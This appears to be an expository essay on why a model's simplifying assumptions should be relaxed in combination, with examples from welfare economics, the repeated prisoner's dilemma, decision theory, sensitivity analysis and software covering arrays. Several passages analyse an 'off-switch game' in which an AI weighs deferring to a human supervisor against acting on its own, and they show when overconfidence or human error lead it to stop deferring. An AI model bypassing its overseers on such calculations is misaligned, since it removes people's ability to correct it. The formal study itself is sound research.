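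Gradoz relates that Lancaster illustrated the theorem with an economy of three industries. The first is competitive and sells at cost. The second is a monopoly that nobody can change, and it sells above cost. The third is a monopoly whose price the government regulates. Lancaster showed that the regulated price should generally be above cost, although the textbook rule would set it at cost. If the third industry sold at cost, its product would be too cheap compared with the second industry's, and people would buy too much of the third's product and too little of the second's. A somewhat higher price reduces that distortion but creates a smaller one elsewhere.

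Two flaws in one market can cancel completely. Suppose buyers will pay a price of P = 10 − Q for a quantity Q, and each unit costs 2 to make. The conclusion being tested is that the market produces the efficient quantity, meaning the quantity at which the last unit is worth what it costs society. The baseline model makes the simplifying assumptions that firms compete and that production harms nobody. One relaxation replaces the competing firms with a monopolist. The other adds pollution, which does 4 of damage per unit to people who neither make nor buy the product.

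Competing firms produce until the price falls to their own cost of 2, which gives 8 units. A monopolist knows that selling more lowers the price on every unit. Its revenue is (10 − Q)Q, so one more unit brings in 10 − 2Q, and it produces 4 units, where this equals the cost of 2. Neither takes pollution damage into account. The efficient quantity is 8 without pollution and 4 with it, because pollution raises the full cost of a unit to 6.

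| | No pollution | Damage of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | Produce 8, efficient quantity 8: conclusion holds | Produce 8, efficient quantity 4: conclusion fails |
| Monopolist | Produces 4, efficient quantity 8: conclusion fails | Produces 4, efficient quantity 4: conclusion holds |

The conclusion fails here when either simplification is removed alone, so a modeller who tests them one at a time would probably abandon it. Yet it holds when both are removed, because the monopolist, in restricting output to keep the price up, happens to cut exactly the output that pollution makes wasteful.

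Adding the effects would have predicted this, provided that the modeller kept their signs. The monopoly alone produces 4 units fewer than the efficient quantity and pollution alone leads to 4 more, so the sum is zero, which is correct. If she had recorded only the size of the social loss, she would have lost the signs. Each flaw alone causes a loss of 8 (half of 4 units times a gap of 4 between value and cost), so adding the losses predicts 16, when the true joint loss is 0. The quick check therefore works better on a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as units above or below the efficient level, than on one that measures only the size of the loss. It works even less well on verdicts of success or failure, because adding two failures can't predict a success.

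The exact match depends on the chosen numbers. If the damage were 2 per unit, the efficient quantity would be 6 and the monopolist would produce 2 units too few. If it were 6, the efficient quantity would be 2 and the monopolist would produce 2 too many. The textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* states that, in general, a competitive market always produces too much of a polluting good, whereas a market without full competition may produce too much or too little. Even partial cancellation matters, because in this example the monopolist causes a smaller loss than competing firms would whenever the damage is above 2 per unit.

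The two flaws can cancel only if they also act on the same quantity. If the monopoly sold salt and the pollution came from an unrelated steel industry, there would be too little salt and too much steel, and the two losses would add up to 16.

### False alarms and steps towards realism

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about policies, so applying their theorem to a model's assumptions is an analogy. The satisfied conditions of an ideal economy correspond to the model's realistic assumptions, and social welfare corresponds to the accuracy of its answer. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* provides some precedent by separating the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extending it to other fields, including abstract questions about which moral and political principles to adopt. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that the theory may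 be useful for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Even if it is right about policy, that objection has less force here because the models that need testing are themselves theoretical.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has suggested that getting closer to an ideal does make things better if we describe each situation by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always an improvement. Competition is useful only insofar as it leads to the right quantity, so it doesn't qualify in the example above. The realism of a single assumption doesn't qualify either if the modeller wants a correct conclusion.

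Suppose that the market is a polluting monopoly. A modeller begins with the baseline model and concludes that the quantity is efficient, which happens to be true. She then adds pollution, which makes the model more realistic but leads her to conclude wrongly that the market produces twice as much as it should. If she stops there, she may recommend a tax of 4 per unit, which would be the right remedy for competing firms. The monopolist would then face a cost of 6 per unit and cut its output from 4 to 2, creating a loss of 2 where there had been none. She returns to the correct answer only after she adds the monopoly as well. If she had added the monopoly first, she would have been misled in the other direction and might have recommended breaking it up, which would cause a loss of 8.

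The baseline model reaches the right conclusion about efficiency but gets almost everything else wrong. It predicts sales of 8 units at a price of 2, while the real market sells 4 units at a price of 6. A change in the damage per unit would make its conclusion about efficiency wrong too.

A false alarm can also arise when only one relaxation defeats the conclusion and the other supports it. In the off-switch game with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, raising the human's error rate to 20% lowers D from 0.40 to −0.04, and the AI stops deferring. But if the AI is also underconfident, putting the chance of a good action at 45% instead of the accurate 60%, D is 0.17 and it defers. Someone who tested human error alone would conclude that a 20% error rate defeats deference, which is wrong for the underconfident AI.

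If the conclusion fails when one assumption is relaxed, it is worth checking the signs of the other effects before giving the conclusion up, because one of them may offset the first. Relaxing several assumptions as a group saves time, but if the result doesn't change, the effects may be cancelling rather than absent. An offsetting relaxation should be used to rescue a failed conclusion only if it was listed, along with the size of its effect, before the failure.

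## Checking for assumptions that matter only after another is dropped

In Farhi and Werning's model of promised interest-rate cuts, borrowing limits had an effect only when people also failed to foresee how others would respond. A modeller who tested borrowing limits alone would have found no effect and reasonably ruled them out.

An assumption is *conditionally relevant* if relaxing it has little or no effect while a second assumption is in place, but a large effect once the modeller drops that one too. One-at-a-time tests are worst at finding this pattern. When two relaxations each reduce the margin, the modeller can add up the separate results and get some warning of their joint effect. Relaxing a conditionally relevant assumption on its own gives little or no such warning. Game theory and decision theory each have a well-known example.

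### Repetition and doubt in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.3. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 1.2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −0.3 if the other defects. The conclusion to test is that rational players, meaning those who maximise their own total payoff, never cooperate.

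The baseline model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter here. The players meet only once, and their rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know they are both rational, both know that both know it, and so on.

In the first relaxation, the players play three rounds and know this in advance. Each can now punish a defection in the next round, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out a standard argument, called *backward induction*, that they will still defect in every round. In round three, both defect because there is no later round in which to punish them. In round two, both know that they will defect in round three whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate in round two either. The same reasoning applies to round one, and it works for any fixed number of rounds.

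The second relaxation leaves the game at one round but makes one player unsure about the other. Call them Row and Column. Column thinks there is a 25% chance that Row is a *tit-for-tat* player, who cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever Column did in the round before. In a single round this player simply cooperates. Column gains 0.2 by defecting on him and 0.3 by defecting on a rational Row, so she defects. (The tit-for-tat player does cooperate, but the conclusion is only about rational players.)

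With both relaxations in place, it is again easiest to start from the end.

- **Round three.** Column defects, and so does a rational Row. A tit-for-tat Row copies what Column did in round two.
- **Round two, if both cooperated in round one.** A rational Row defects, because Column will defect in round three anyway. Column still thinks there is a 25% chance that she faces tit-for-tat. If she does and she cooperates, she gets 1 now and 1.2 in round three, when she defects on him. If Row is rational, she gets −0.3 and then 0. Her average is 0.25 × 2.2 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.325. Defecting would give her 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so she cooperates.
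- **Round one.** A rational Row who cooperates gets 1 now and 1.2 in round two, when he defects on Column, for a total of 2.2. If he defects at once he gets 1.2, but he also gives himself away, since a tit-for-tat player never starts by defecting. Both then defect for the rest of the game. So he cooperates.

Column expects 1 + 0.325 = 1.325 from this. If she cooperates in round one and defects from then on, she gets 1.30. If she defects in round one, the most she can get is 1.20. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, and both rational players cooperate in round one. They do so in every other equilibrium too, because Column does better by cooperating however likely a rational Row is to cooperate.

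The table shows how much Column gains by cooperating in round one, compared with the best she can do if she starts by defecting.

| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Column is certain that Row is rational | −0.30: she defects | −0.30: she defects |
| Column sees a 25% chance of tit-for-tat | −0.275: she defects | +0.125: she cooperates |

Repetition alone does not change the figure, and doubt alone raises it by 0.025. Adding these effects to the baseline predicts −0.275 for the fourth cell, far from the threshold. The true figure is +0.125, so the interaction is 0.40, larger than the baseline margin of 0.30.

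The reason is that doubt gives a rational Row a reputation worth keeping. As long as he cooperates, Column can't tell him from a tit-for-tat player, and she goes on cooperating. With only one round he has no use for that reputation, and with three rounds but no doubt he doesn't have it, because Column already knows he is rational.

### How much doubt, and of what kind

The general result comes from Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They found the backward-induction result disturbing because people in many experiments cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more by doing so. Let a be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, b the payoff for being defected on, and δ the chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player. In every equilibrium in which each player's choices are best from each point onwards, given reasonable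 beliefs, the number of rounds in which either player defects is at most

(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ + 2(2a − 5b + 2δ)/(δm),

where m is the smaller of 1 and 2 − a − b. The total number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula. However long the game, only a fixed number of its rounds can be uncooperative.

The proof compares what a rational Row gets from revealing that he is not a tit-for-tat player with what he gets from waiting. If he defects on Column when n rounds are left, he gets at most a in that round and nothing afterwards. If he keeps playing tit-for-tat, he gets at least b in that round and at least δ(n − 2) + 3b − a afterwards. He therefore gets more by waiting whenever n exceeds (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ, which is the first term of the bound. While more rounds than that remain, each defection by Column lowers her payoff by at least m and provokes a defection from Row, which gives the second term.

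With the payoffs used above and a 25% chance of tit-for-tat, the bound is 51.6, so at least 949 rounds of a thousand-round game are fully cooperative. If the chance is only 1%, the bound rises to 1,146, which is too high to guarantee any cooperative rounds in a thousand-round game but guarantees at least 8,854 in a game of ten thousand. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, and cooperation does occur in the three-round game even though the bound is far above three. Still, a modeller who claims that slight doubt is harmless should state the number of rounds to which the claim applies.

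The result depends on the kind of doubt as well as the amount. Suppose Column instead suspects that Row enjoys cooperating with a cooperator, so that his payoff for defecting against one is below 1. Kreps and colleagues report that if only Column has this doubt, both players still defect in every round. If each player suspects this of the other, long cooperation becomes possible, but so does constant defection. The conclusion therefore survives the combined change of repeating the game and letting one player doubt the other's payoffs, and is at risk only when both players have the doubt.

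Much more remote doubts can also matter. Suppose Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row is not sure that she knows. He keeps imitating one in the hope of deceiving her, and she plays along because she gains from it too. This version changes only what Row knows about Column's knowledge. Few modellers would think to list that as a simplification, and it would make no difference in a one-round game.

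Several other assumptions also start to matter once the game is repeated. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more. Cooperating in all but the last few rounds of a long game can count as an equilibrium if players ignore small differences in their total payoff. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if players have too little memory or computing power to carry out a plan that defects only near the end. Relaxing any of these assumptions in a one-round game would not change the conclusion, because players have no number of rounds to be unsure of and nothing to remember, and a player who ignores differences smaller than 0.2 still defects.

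According to the encyclopedia, these approaches also allow many uncooperative equilibria alongside the cooperative ones. This is less of a problem for the tit-for-tat version than for most, because it limits defection in every equilibrium of the kind described. The tit-for-tat version also has some experimental support. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

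### When an agent refuses free information

The second example starts from Good's theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had written an unpublished proof, and Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

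The proof is short. Let g(j, k) be what option j adds to the agent's expected utility through the cases in which the evidence gives result k. An agent who doesn't look has to choose one option for all results, so she gets

max over j of [the sum over k of g(j, k)].

An agent who looks can choose the best option for each result, so she expects

the sum over k of [max over j of g(j, k)].

Looking can't reduce the amount, because she could always choose the same option whatever she saw. It increases the amount if some result would change her choice.

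In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Observing something must not change it. His counterexample is a film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The conclusion in this example is that an agent never refuses free information. In the baseline model, the agent maximises expected value and makes a single choice with nothing to learn beforehand. One relaxation lets the agent learn something before choosing. The other changes how the agent treats risk, so that a chance p of winning a prize counts as (p + p²)/2. A certainty still counts in full, but a 50% chance counts as only 37.5%. This second relaxation is realistic enough, since experiments have long shown that people systematically depart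 from expected-utility theory.

This agent prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, which she values at 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880. But when both probabilities are divided by four, she prefers the chance of 4,000. She values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 480 and a 25% chance of 3,000 at 468.75.

The two pairs can be combined. An event has a 25% chance of occurring. If it does not occur, the agent gets nothing. If it does, she gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, depending on which she has picked. Before she picks, someone offers to tell her for free whether the event has occurred.

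If she declines, she chooses a 20% chance of 4,000, worth 480 to her, over a 25% chance of 3,000. If she accepts and hears that the event has occurred, she will prefer the certain 3,000, so accepting now gives her a 25% chance of 3,000, worth 468.75 to her. She therefore declines, and would pay up to 11.25 not to be told whether the event has occurred.

| | One choice, nothing to learn first | Free information before the choice |
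|---|---|---|
| Agent maximises expected value | Nothing to refuse: conclusion holds | Worth 800 with or without the information: she does not refuse |
| Agent counts a chance p as (p + p²)/2 | Nothing to refuse: conclusion holds | Worth 480 without the information and 468.75 with it: she refuses |

The left-hand column is a weaker kind of pass than any in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agent has no information to refuse and the conclusion would hold whatever her attitude to risk. A player in the one-round prisoner's dilemma could have cooperated but chose not to.

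### How general the refusal is

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that for any agent who violates *independence*, not just one who uses this formula, a choice of the same form can be constructed in which she turns down free information. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The agent above violates it because her preference for the 3,000 reverses when both options are mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Wakker sets aside other reasons for not wanting to know, such as fear of bad news, and argues that a modeller who thinks they matter should model them explicitly.

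The construction depends on the information being imperfect. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that agents who violate independence still never refuse perfect information, provided that they satisfy a weak condition about preferring better outcomes. In the example, if the agent could also learn whether the 80% chance would come in, she would take the 4,000 whenever it was going to win and the 3,000 otherwise. Her chance of getting at least 3,000 would be 25%, and her chance of getting a further 1,000 would be 20%. With her weights, that is worth 468.75 + 120 = 588.75, well above the 480 that choosing without information is worth, so she would accept perfect information even though she refuses partial information.

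Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, also noted that the refusal need not follow if each gamble has its own event, rather than a single event governing both. If the two options depend on separate, independent events with a 25% chance each, and the agent learns about both, she can pick whichever option can still pay out. With the same weights, the information then raises the value of her prospects from 480 to about 926. A modeller who tested the pair of assumptions with this version would find no reversal, despite relaxing both.

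### Plan-keeping as a third assumption

The agent refuses the information because she foresees that it would change her mind. Before hearing it, she would like to commit to the 4,000 gamble whatever she hears. If she could keep to that plan, the information would do no harm and she would have no reason to refuse it, since she would ignore the answer and keep the prospect worth 480.

Wakker considers this reply. His argument assumes that the agent cannot fix her later choice in advance. When the time comes, she takes the certain 3,000 because she then prefers it, and she knows beforehand that she will.

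So the table has a third assumption behind it. If the baseline model also assumes that the agent keeps to her plans, there are three relaxations to make: let her weight chances, let her learn before choosing, and let her abandon a plan she no longer likes. Each of them passes alone. So does every pair:

- An agent who weights chances and learns first, but keeps to her plan, loses nothing by listening.
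- An agent who learns first and is free to abandon her plan, but maximises expected value, finds that her later preferences agree with the plan anyway.
- An agent who weights chances and may abandon plans, but makes only one choice, has nothing to learn.

The conclusion fails only when all three assumptions are relaxed, so a modeller who tested each one alone and then every pair would still have missed the failure.

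Plan-keeping has drawbacks too. In the same commentaries, Irving LaValle points out that an agent who violates independence and wants to choose well has to compare complete plans for everything that might happen, which quickly becomes unmanageable. She also can't shorten the problem by replacing its later part with a single value. In the example, the choice after the event is worth 3,000 to her, but someone who wrote 3,000 in its place would value the whole problem at 468.75 and miss the plan worth 480. This shortcut is harmless for an expected-utility maximiser. Ending a model at a convenient point can therefore become a damaging simplification when the modeller changes how the agent treats risk, even if the ending stays the same.

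Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is rational. Wakker thinks a good theory of choice should always have agents accept free information, and he takes the refusal as an argument for independence. Lara Buchak, who defends a form of risk-weighting, argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking for more evidence is sometimes not a rational way to pursue one's ends, because the gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further and hold that, if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable from the standpoint of forming accurate beliefs. A modeller doesn't have to settle this. If her conclusion is about what agents do, it is enough that some of them weight chances and don't keep to their plans. If it is about *rational* agents, she has to say which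 of these departures she counts as irrational.

### Questions that expose such pairs

When a factor has exactly zero effect in a model, the model often gives it no way to act, since most factors that a modeller lists have at least a small influence on the world. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player's habit of copying has no effect because he has no earlier move to copy. In the single choice, an odd attitude to risk can't lead to a refusal of information because nobody offers any. Once the modeller knows what the factor needs in order to act, she can usually tell which other assumption is blocking it.

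For each assumption that seems to do nothing, three questions catch many of these cases.

Asking what each assumption would affect if agents could learn reveals assumptions about how agents weigh risks, whether they revise their beliefs correctly and whether they stick to earlier decisions.

If players could act again, the assumptions likely to start to matter are those about reputation, memory, and what players believe about each other or about how long the game will last.

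One check is to ask what would change if the parties in the model differed from one another. In the off-switch game, adding a second supervisor with the same aims and knowledge as the first changes nothing. Likewise, letting the AI and the human communicate can matter only once one of them knows something the other doesn't.

In the earlier two-outcome off-switch game, the action has an 80% chance of being good, asking lowers the payoff by 0.12, and the human errs 12% of the time. The AI acts without asking because deferring is worse by 0.04. The game also assumes that the AI knows the human's error rate. If the AI instead thinks she is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to err 24% of the time, this makes no difference in a single round, because the advantage of deferring depends only on the average error rate, which is still 12%.

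If there are later rounds, the AI could learn which kind of person it is dealing with. Deferring to the reliable human is better than acting by 0.08 a round, and deferring to the unreliable one is worse by 0.16. In the simplest case, deferring once shows the AI which kind she is. It then loses 0.04 on average in the first round for an even chance of gaining 0.08 in every later one, so it defers if at least two more rounds follow. Neither repeating the game with a known error rate nor making the AI uncertain about that rate in a single round would have changed its choice, but together they make it defer, at least at first. If it takes more answers to learn how reliable she is, the AI needs more rounds to recover what it loses by deferring.

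## Choosing which combinations of assumptions to test

A modeller can find some of the combinations that matter by asking what conditions each assumption needs to have an effect, but she will find only those she thinks of. Ten simplifications, each kept or relaxed, give 1,024 combinations, so she has to pick a few unless the model is very easy to solve. Most modellers pick the baseline model and each single relaxation, which is a poor choice for finding joint reversals.

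### What one-at-a-time tests miss

The same problem comes up in *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, which can include assumptions as well as numbers. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Suppose a model has three inputs, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and the modeller's best guess for each is 0.5. The possible combinations fill a cube, with her best guess at the centre. If she changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 0.5, she can reach the centres of the cube's faces but never its corners. Every combination she tries lies within the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills less than 0.25% of the space, so more than 99.75% of the combinations lie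 further from her best guess than any she has tried.

A baseline model made of simplifications usually sits at a corner of the cube of possible combinations, because an error rate or a cost can only rise from zero. With ten simplifications, 0.25% of the combinations are at least as close to the baseline as a single full relaxation is. The share is the same for a baseline at the centre, where a full relaxation covers half the length of a side. From the corner baseline, the opposite corner, where every simplification is fully relaxed, is more than three times as far away as a single full relaxation.

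The argument shows how little of the space these tests reach, but not that anything surprising happens in the rest. Any finite number of tests fills none of the cube's volume. If the effects add, the single relaxations are enough to predict the result at every corner. Saltelli makes a similar exception, accepting one-at-a-time tests for models proven to be linear.

Few models meet that condition. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the twenty most cited articles on sensitivity analysis from each of 19 subject areas. The reviewers read 324 articles, all from 2012 to 2017, and kept 280. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear, and 61% were clearly nonlinear. Of the articles, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% varied several together, and 25% were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. The abstract gives a higher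 figure, 42%, for papers that fail to explore the inputs properly. A table in the 2017 preprint also has 42%, in a two-way split without an unclear category.

Saltelli gave a much larger figure, 96%, in a popular article, UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). That figure came from an earlier study that searched for keywords and did not read the papers. Such a search misses authors who vary inputs together without using the technical names. The review is more reliable, but it is weak evidence about theorists who drop a proof's assumptions one by one, because its search only found articles that used the term "sensitivity analysis".

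Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers still change one input at a time, besides the ease of interpreting a single change. Changing many inputs at once makes a computer model more likely to crash, though they consider this an advantage because crashes expose programming errors. Researchers also copy the methods of influential papers. Another reason, which they take from the economist Edward Leamer, is that an honest test can produce a range of results too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model.

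### Full and fractional designs

The cost of testing rises steeply with the size of the combinations. For ten yes-or-no assumptions, the counts are:

| Combinations tested | Runs |
|---|---|
| The baseline and each single relaxation | 11 |
| All pairs as well | 56 |
| All triples as well | 176 |
| Every combination | 1,024 |

Whether 1,024 combinations are too many to test depends on the model. A spreadsheet can evaluate a formula like the one for D 1,024 times in a moment, but if each combination needs its own proof, even 56 is impractical. The 1,024 figure also assumes that each assumption is relaxed by only one amount. With two possible amounts for each, there are 59,049 combinations.

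Statisticians call a test of every combination a *full factorial design*. The off-switch game with equal stakes is small enough to show a complete one. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being good and the AI knows this. The three relaxations are that the AI overestimates the chance at 80%, that the human errs 12% of the time, and that asking the human lowers the payoff by 0.12. The advantage of deferring is again D = 1 − p − e − c.

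| What is relaxed | D | Half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | A |
| AI's estimate | 0.20 | B |
| Human error | 0.18 | B |
| Cost of asking | 0.18 | B |
| AI's estimate and human error | 0.08 | A |
| AI's estimate and cost of asking | 0.08 | A |
| Human error and cost of asking | 0.06 | A |
| All three | −0.04 | B |

The AI defers in seven of the eight cases, all but the one with everything relaxed.

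A *fractional factorial design* runs only a chosen part of the full set. The last column splits the eight cases into two halves of four. Each half relaxes each assumption in exactly two cases and includes every pair of settings, such as "the human errs and asking is free", exactly once. The halves are equally good by the usual standards for such designs, but a modeller who ran only half A, which consists of the baseline and the three cases with two assumptions relaxed, would miss the reversal in half B. A modeller who runs a fraction should choose one that includes the case with every assumption relaxed.

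Running only a fraction of the combinations also causes *confounding*, which means the design can't separate one effect from another. The version of the game with unequal stakes, where a good action gains 3 and a bad one loses 1, shows how misleading this can be. As before, the AI's estimate rises from 60% to 76% and the human errs 10% of the time. If asking also lowers the payoff by 0.01, D falls by exactly 0.01 in every case.

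In half A, asking is free in two runs, the baseline (D = 0.40) and the run that combines the other two relaxations (D = −0.012), and the average D is 0.194. Asking costs 0.01 in the other two runs (D = 0.23 and 0.17), and the average is 0.20. From half A alone, the modeller would conclude that charging for an answer makes the AI slightly more willing to ask. Her mistake comes from the interaction between overconfidence and human error, which lowers D only in a run where asking is free. In half B the error goes the other way, and the charge appears to lower D by 0.026. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct reduction, 0.01.

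Larger fractions reduce this problem, and sixteen runs are enough to estimate ten separate effects if their interactions are small. But a modeller looking for joint reversals can't assume that. She also gains less from these designs than their inventors did. According to *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, statisticians developed them in the early twentieth century for costly experiments with noisy results. Averaging over several runs reduces noise, but a formal model has none, so it matters more whether the design includes the combination that reverses the conclusion.

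### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same concern, because a program may work for months and then crash on an unusual combination of settings. Their usual tool is the *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of a given number of settings appears at least once. In a *pairwise* array, every pair appears. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols, where four tests cover every pair. These tests have the same pattern as half A above.

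Pairwise arrays grow very slowly with the number of assumptions. Six runs are enough for ten yes-or-no assumptions. In the first run, the modeller keeps all ten. She then relaxes each assumption in three of the other five runs, using a different set of three for each assumption, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three runs from five. Any two of these sets share at least one run, so every pair of assumptions is relaxed together at least once. Each set also contains a run that the other lacks, which covers the cases where one assumption is relaxed and the other kept. The first run covers the case where both are kept.

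Such an array often covers more combinations than it is designed to cover, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out for software in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*. In the six-run array, 90 of the 120 possible triples of assumptions are also relaxed together in at least one run.

The case for small arrays in software testing rests on evidence about real failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that in one NASA application a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. In every application they studied, combinations of no more than four to six settings could trigger all the failures. They warn that pairwise testing may still miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial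 Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six settings is, within reason, as good as testing everything.

This evidence doesn't carry over well to formal models. A bug typically sits in code that runs only when a few conditions hold. Kuhn and colleagues' example is a fault that appears when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. But when relaxations each reduce the margin by which a conclusion holds, it can take all ten to reverse the conclusion. A covering array for smaller combinations isn't guaranteed to include that case.

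Covering arrays are more useful for finding failures that disappear when every assumption is relaxed. Suppose the conclusion fails whenever one assumption is relaxed and a second is kept, but relaxing the second as well offsets the effect of the first. Testing only the full relaxation would miss this failure. A pairwise array must include a case where it occurs, however the other eight assumptions are set, because the array covers every combination of settings for any two assumptions.

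### Relaxing everything at once

The simplest first test of joint effects is a single run with every simplification relaxed. If D is above zero in that run, and each relaxation can only lower D or leave it unchanged, whatever else is relaxed, then D is above zero for every other combination too. This is because making the missing relaxations one by one, starting from any other combination, never raises D, so D must have been above zero at the start if it is above zero at the end. In the equal-stakes game, if the action's chance of being good is 60% and the AI overestimates it at 70%, D is 0.06 with all three relaxations in place. This one run is enough to show that D is above zero for all eight combinations, and with ten relaxations one such run would cover 1,024.

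The condition is about the direction of the effects only. They may interact as strongly as they like. In the game with unequal stakes and a cost of asking,

D = (1 − p)(1 − e) − 3pe − c.

For any e and c, raising p reduces the first term and either increases the amount subtracted in the second or leaves it unchanged. Raising e does the same, and c is subtracted directly. The condition therefore holds, even though the effects of p and e aren't additive.

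If the model has a formula, the modeller can check the direction this way, one relaxation at a time. She needs to check the whole range that the relaxations cover, because the formula may change within it. With equal stakes, D = 1 − p − e − c holds only while p is at least one half. Below that, the AI's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, and D becomes p − e − c, which rises with p instead of falling. If e and c are both zero and the AI's estimate p moves from 40% to 55%, D rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

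Without a formula, she can test the direction of each relaxation's effect twice, once with all the other assumptions in place and once with all of them relaxed. The one-at-a-time test already covers the first case. For the second, she starts from the fully relaxed model and restores each assumption separately. With ten assumptions, the two tests take 22 runs. If the directions agree, that is evidence that the direction is always the same, but not proof, because the other nine assumptions can be combined in 512 ways and she has tried only two.

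Restoring assumptions one at a time from the fully relaxed model is worth the trouble. In the example of the AI that learns how reliable its supervisor is, adding either repetition or uncertainty about her error rate to the baseline has no effect. In the fully relaxed model, the AI defers in order to learn, but restoring either assumption makes it stop deferring. The modeller would then know that these two relaxations together can support the conclusion, and that a pass with everything relaxed may depend on them.

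When effects can cancel, finding that the conclusion holds with every assumption relaxed is evidence only about that combination. For instance, the polluting monopolist produces the efficient quantity, but with monopoly or pollution alone the quantity would be inefficient. This matters if the modeller doubts that every relaxation applies in every case she cares about. For example, some supervisors might see the same AI for many rounds and others only once.

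She can still rule out a reversal in every combination with one run if she knows whether each relaxation helps or hurts the conclusion, and that this doesn't depend on which other assumptions are relaxed. In that run, she relaxes all the assumptions whose relaxation hurts the conclusion and keeps the rest. Every other combination has a D at least as high, so if the conclusion holds in this run, it holds in all of them. The run gives the worst case even when effects interact, whereas adding up the harmful effects gives it only when effects add.

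However, the fully relaxed model may be the hardest one to solve. If the modeller can't prove a general result, she may still be able to solve the model numerically for one set of values, which is enough to reveal a reversal. If she can't do that either, she can relax as many of the harmful assumptions as possible and name the ones she kept.

### Finding the relaxations responsible

If the conclusion fails with every assumption relaxed, the modeller will want to know which relaxations cause the failure. She starts from the fully relaxed model and restores the assumptions one at a time. If the conclusion still fails after she restores an assumption, relaxing it wasn't needed for the failure, and she leaves it restored. If the conclusion now holds, relaxing it was needed, and she relaxes it again before restoring the next.

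In the three-relaxation table, restoring any one of the assumptions brings D back to at least 0.06, so all three relaxations are needed. A fourth makes the search more interesting. Suppose the action again has a 70% chance of being good, so the margin is 0.30, and the relaxations are:

- the AI overestimates the chance at 90%, which lowers D by 0.20
- the human errs 12% of the time, which lowers D by 0.12
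- answering takes up her time, which lowers D by 0.12
- the delay makes the action less valuable, which lowers D by 0.08.

With all four in place, D is −0.22. The result of the search depends on where it begins.

| Step | Largest effect first | Smallest effect first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the AI's estimate: D = −0.02, leave restored | Remove the delay: D = −0.14, leave restored |
| 2 | Remove human error: D = 0.10, put back | Make her time free: D = −0.02, leave restored |
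| 3 | Make her time free: D = 0.10, put back | Remove human error: D = 0.10, put back |
| 4 | Remove the delay: D = 0.06, put back | Correct the AI's estimate: D = 0.18, put back |
| Responsible set | Human error, her time and the delay | Overconfidence and human error |

Both answers are correct because the conclusion fails under each whole set and holds again if any one member is removed, but only the second has the fewest possible members. If the effects add, restoring the smallest effects first always gives a set of this minimum size. Other sets may be equally small, and here overconfidence and the cost of her time also form one. The modeller can find it by keeping the human free of error and repeating the search.

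She may not want the smallest set, though, because a critic can easily dismiss a reversal that depends on a 90% estimate when the truth is 70%. If she first restores the assumptions whose relaxations have the weakest evidence, she can see whether the well-supported relaxations reverse the conclusion on their own.

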